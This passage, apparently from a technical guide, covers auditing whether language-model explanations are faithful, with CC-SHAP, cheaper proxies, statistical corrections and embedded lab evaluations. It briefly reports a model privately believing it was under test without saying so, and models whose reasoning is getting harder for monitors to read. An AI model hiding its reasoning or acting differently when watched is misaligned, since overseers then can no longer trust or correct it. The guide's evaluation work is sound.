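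In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information. For an attribution audit, the likely difficulty is publishing costs, because Anthropic counts compute information as commercially sensitive and readers could estimate a model's size from the time a forward pass takes. An auditor can avoid this by reporting costs as numbers of forward passes.

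OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work on site in a secure environment, within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. One of the team's questions is whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access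 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

None of this guarantees that an assessor can run attributions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have. Being inside a company doesn't guarantee enough compute either. Finishing the 270,000 GPU-hours in the table during a six-week pilot (about 1,000 hours) would take about 270 GPUs running day and night. Assessors should agree on a compute allowance before they start.

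Auditors may also need to test earlier checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses problems that arise earlier in development. Each extra checkpoint costs as much to test as another model. Neighbouring checkpoints are also likely to have similar scores, which makes them hard to rank.

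### How far to trust tools that read activations

Access to internals allows tests that don't depend on what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to translate a target model's internal activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text, rewarding accurate reconstruction. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

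The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor should treat such a description as a lead and test it, for example by changing the prompt or patching the activation.

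The trends that led Lindsey to develop these tools also affect text-only audits. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, Lindsey expects that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. An evaluator who validated a text-based proxy on last year's models would then need to validate it again.

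### Correcting a proxy's average

An auditor who can run CC-SHAP, but not on everything, can combine it with a proxy in two stages. The auditor first runs the proxy on all N outputs of a model, then runs CC-SHAP on a random subset of n. With X for the proxy score and Y for the reference score, the estimate of the model's average reference score is

estimate = average of Y over the subset + λ × (average of X over all outputs − average of X over the subset)

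If λ is 1, this equals the proxy's overall average plus the average of its error, Y − X, in the subset. Suppose the proxy averages 0.30 over 1,000 outputs and 0.32 over a random 100 of them, and CC-SHAP averages 0.15 over the same 100. The subset scores slightly higher on the proxy than the full set does, so the estimate is lower than the subset's CC-SHAP average. With λ at 0.8, it is 0.15 + 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.32), or 0.134.

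Statisticians call X a control variate. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version in 2023 called prediction-powered inference, which evaluators of language models use to combine human ratings with automatic ones. In an example from *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), an evaluator without this method would have to choose between 100 human ratings, which are unbiased but leave a wide margin of error, and 5,000 automatic ratings, which have a narrow margin around a value that may be wrong.

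A random subset has the same expected proxy average as the full set, so the term in brackets is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased. This holds for any fixed λ, no matter how biased the proxy is.

To find the saving, rewrite the estimate as the subset's average of Y − λX plus λ times the overall average of X. If N is much larger than n, the overall average has very little sampling noise, so

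variance of the estimate ≈ Var(Y − λX) / n = [ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(X, Y) + λ² Var(X) ] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Substituting that value gives

variance of the estimate ≈ Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between proxy and reference across the model's outputs. Without the proxy, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. Each expensive example is therefore worth 1/(1 − ρ²) examples without the proxy, which is about five when the correlation is 0.9 but only 1.3 when it is 0.5.

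The auditor can estimate λ from the subset, but this introduces a small bias that shrinks as n grows. With only a few dozen examples, taking λ from an earlier pilot is safer. Setting λ to 1 can lose the proxy's benefit. If X and Y have the same spread, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 then doesn't improve the estimate, and a weaker one makes it worse than using no proxy.

The next table shows how many CC-SHAP examples per model give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two models at the 5% significance level. It assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that the proxy runs on many more outputs than CC-SHAP.

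| True gap in average CC-SHAP | No proxy | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 110 | 27 |
| 0.04 | 880 | 660 | 170 |
| 0.01 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 2,700 |

A gap of 0.01 is hard to detect even with a very good proxy. Three of the Llama 2 models were that close on ComVE, and an auditor with a limited budget should report such models as tied.

### When a proxy is too expensive to help

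The proxy also takes compute, and this can cancel the saving. Let c be the cost of one proxy score, including writing the output that it scores, as a fraction of the cost of one reference score. When N is not much larger than n, noise in the proxy's overall average adds Var(Y) × ρ²/N to the variance. If the auditor can afford B reference scores in total and splits the money between n and N in the best way, then

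smallest variance = Var(Y) × [ √(1 − ρ²) + ρ√c ]² / B

Spending everything on the reference gives Var(Y)/B. The proxy is therefore worth using only if the term in square brackets is below 1.

| Correlation with the reference | Value of each expensive example | Highest useful cost of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.005 | 0.1% of the reference |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 39% |
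| 0.95 | 10.3 | 52% |

This rules out some proxies that look attractive at first. For a 100-token question, leave-one-out and integrated gradients with 25 points each take about half as much compute as CC-SHAP. Either would need a correlation above 0.94 with CC-SHAP, and an auditor who doesn't expect that should run CC-SHAP on fewer examples instead. (Integrated gradients becomes more useful for longer questions, because its cost doesn't depend on the number of masks.)

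Counterfactual Edits takes little compute, but its average correlation with CC-SHAP within a model was 0.07. With a correlation that low, using it as a proxy lets an auditor run CC-SHAP on only one fewer example in every 200.

Shapley estimates from fewer masks are a more promising first stage. When Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues cut KernelSHAP from 1,500 masked inputs to 200, the scores correlated at 0.99 with the originals. That takes 13% of the reference's compute, and the same budget would be worth about four times as much by the formula above. The correlation would probably be lower for CC-SHAP. A single gradient for each whole output takes about 2% as much compute as CC-SHAP, but no one has published its correlation with CC-SHAP. A pilot on 100 random outputs per model would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.5.

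If the proxy's errors vary more for some kinds of output than for others, the auditor can save more by sampling those kinds more heavily. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the data into groups, correct the proxy within each one, and combine the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. Suppose 800 of a model's explanations are short, with proxy errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 200 are long, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best number of reference scores for a group is proportional to its size times its standard deviation. That product is 80 for both groups, so the auditor would use 50 of 100 reference scores on each. If the errors average zero in both groups, the standard error is 0.016, compared with 0.020 for a simple random subset of 100. Reaching the same precision with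 a simple random subset would take 156 examples.

### A separate correction for every model

The auditor must run the reference on a random subset of each model's own outputs. Measuring the proxy's error once, on all the models together, would cost less, but it would remove only the error that the models share.

In the earlier example, a proxy with biases of +0.06, 0 and −0.06 reversed the order of three models. The average error is zero, so a pooled correction changes nothing. Separate corrections subtract 0.06 from the first model's score and add 0.06 to the third's, which restores the true order. A new version of a model may have a different bias, so an auditor can't reuse last year's correction for it.

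The auditor can use the same questions in every model's subset, as long as they are chosen at random. This usually helps, because a question that lowers every model's score then doesn't affect the differences between models. Models can also share a value of λ, since a poor λ makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

An audit of dozens of models and tasks may have too few reference scores for each combination. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) addresses a similar shortage of human ratings. It uses automatic ratings to train a statistical model of how prompts and language models resemble one another, then aligns the result with a small set of human ratings. A method like this can estimate scores for combinations with almost no reference data, but it relies partly on the assumption that similar models have similar errors. An auditor who wants to rank those models should test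 this assumption on a few of them with full subsets of reference scores.

The subset should not consist of outputs the proxy flagged, because the proxy's errors on those may be atypical, as they were for the largest estimates in attribution patching.

### Searching for suspicious outputs

A correct average doesn't help an auditor who wants to find individual unfaithful explanations. This auditor runs the proxy on every output, flags the ones that score worst, and examines those with CC-SHAP or by hand. A bias that shifts all of a model's scores equally doesn't change which outputs are flagged, but the auditor will miss any unfaithful explanation that the proxy scores well.

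Young's pipeline for detecting unacknowledged hints shows why an audit should also check unflagged traces. The judge agreed with 60% of the pipeline's flags, but it also classified as unfaithful about 2,000 of the roughly 8,500 traces (24%) that the pipeline had not flagged. A check of 50 randomly chosen unflagged traces would have found about 12 such cases.

The auditor should therefore always run the reference on some unflagged outputs, chosen at random. Since CC-SHAP has no built-in threshold, the auditor must also decide beforehand which scores count as unfaithful. If a share q of the unflagged outputs is unfaithful, the probability that m random checks find none is (1 − q)^m. The 95% upper bound on q is the value for which this probability is 5%:

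q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

Suppose a model has 10,000 outputs and the proxy flags 500, of which 200 turn out to be unfaithful. The auditor then checks 300 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs.

| Unfaithful outputs found in 300 checks | Upper bound on the unflagged share | Unfaithful outputs missed, at most | Share of all unfaithful outputs missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 94 | 32% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 149 | 43% |
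| 2 | 2.1% | 198 | 50% |

Even if the auditor finds no unfaithful outputs in all 300 checks, the proxy may have missed almost a third of them, because there are 19 times as many unflagged outputs as flagged ones and up to 1% of the unflagged ones could be unfaithful. To show that the proxy missed no more than a tenth, the auditor would need to make about 1,300 checks and find no unfaithful outputs. With the 500 flagged outputs, that makes 1,800 reference scores, less than a fifth of a complete run.

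The random checks also help the auditor decide how many outputs to flag. If the last 100 flagged outputs contain no higher share of unfaithful explanations than the random unflagged ones, flagging further down the proxy's ranking is no better than picking outputs at random.

Auditors shouldn't rank models by counts of flagged outputs, since a proxy may flag one model's outputs more readily than another's. They can estimate the total number of unfaithful outputs by adding those found among the flagged outputs to a projection from the random checks of unflagged outputs. With two unfaithful outputs in 300 checks, the projection for the 9,500 unflagged outputs is 9,500 × 2/300, or about 63. Adding the 200 found among the flagged outputs gives a total of 263 out of 10,000. The margin of error is wide because the projection depends on two cases.

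These bounds concern agreement with the reference, CC-SHAP. If CC-SHAP gives an unfaithful explanation a high score, more random checks with CC-SHAP won't reveal the error, so people should also examine at least some of the unflagged outputs.

### Matching the proxy to the purpose

Each row of the table lists the minimum access its method needs. "Probabilities" means the probabilities of any text the evaluator supplies.

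| Purpose | Access | What to run on everything | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the passages behind one answer | Probabilities | Leave-one-out on paragraphs, then on sentences in the important ones | Run the model on the retained passages alone |
| Find the passages in a very long document | Text only | A smaller stand-in model | Delete the top passages and see whether the large model's answer changes |
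| Choose one model's outputs for people to read | Text only | Planted hints, with a language model judging each explanation | People read random unflagged outputs |
| Choose one model's outputs for people to read | Gradients | One gradient for each answer and each explanation | CC-SHAP on random unflagged outputs |
| Rank models | Text only | Phi-CCT, or F-AUROC if explanations differ in length or answers change at different rates | Repeat with other kinds of insertion, and don't present the result as a CC-SHAP ranking |
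| Rank models | Probabilities | Shapley estimates from few masks | Estimates from many masks on a random subset for every model |
| Rank models or checkpoints | Gradients | One gradient for each answer and each explanation, if a pilot finds a high correlation with CC-SHAP | CC-SHAP on a random subset for every model or checkpoint |
| Monitor one model for a long time | Internals | A trained explainer | New Shapley values on random outputs after every update |
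| Look for reasons that a model doesn't write down | Internals | Text descriptions of activations | Patch the activations or change the prompt |
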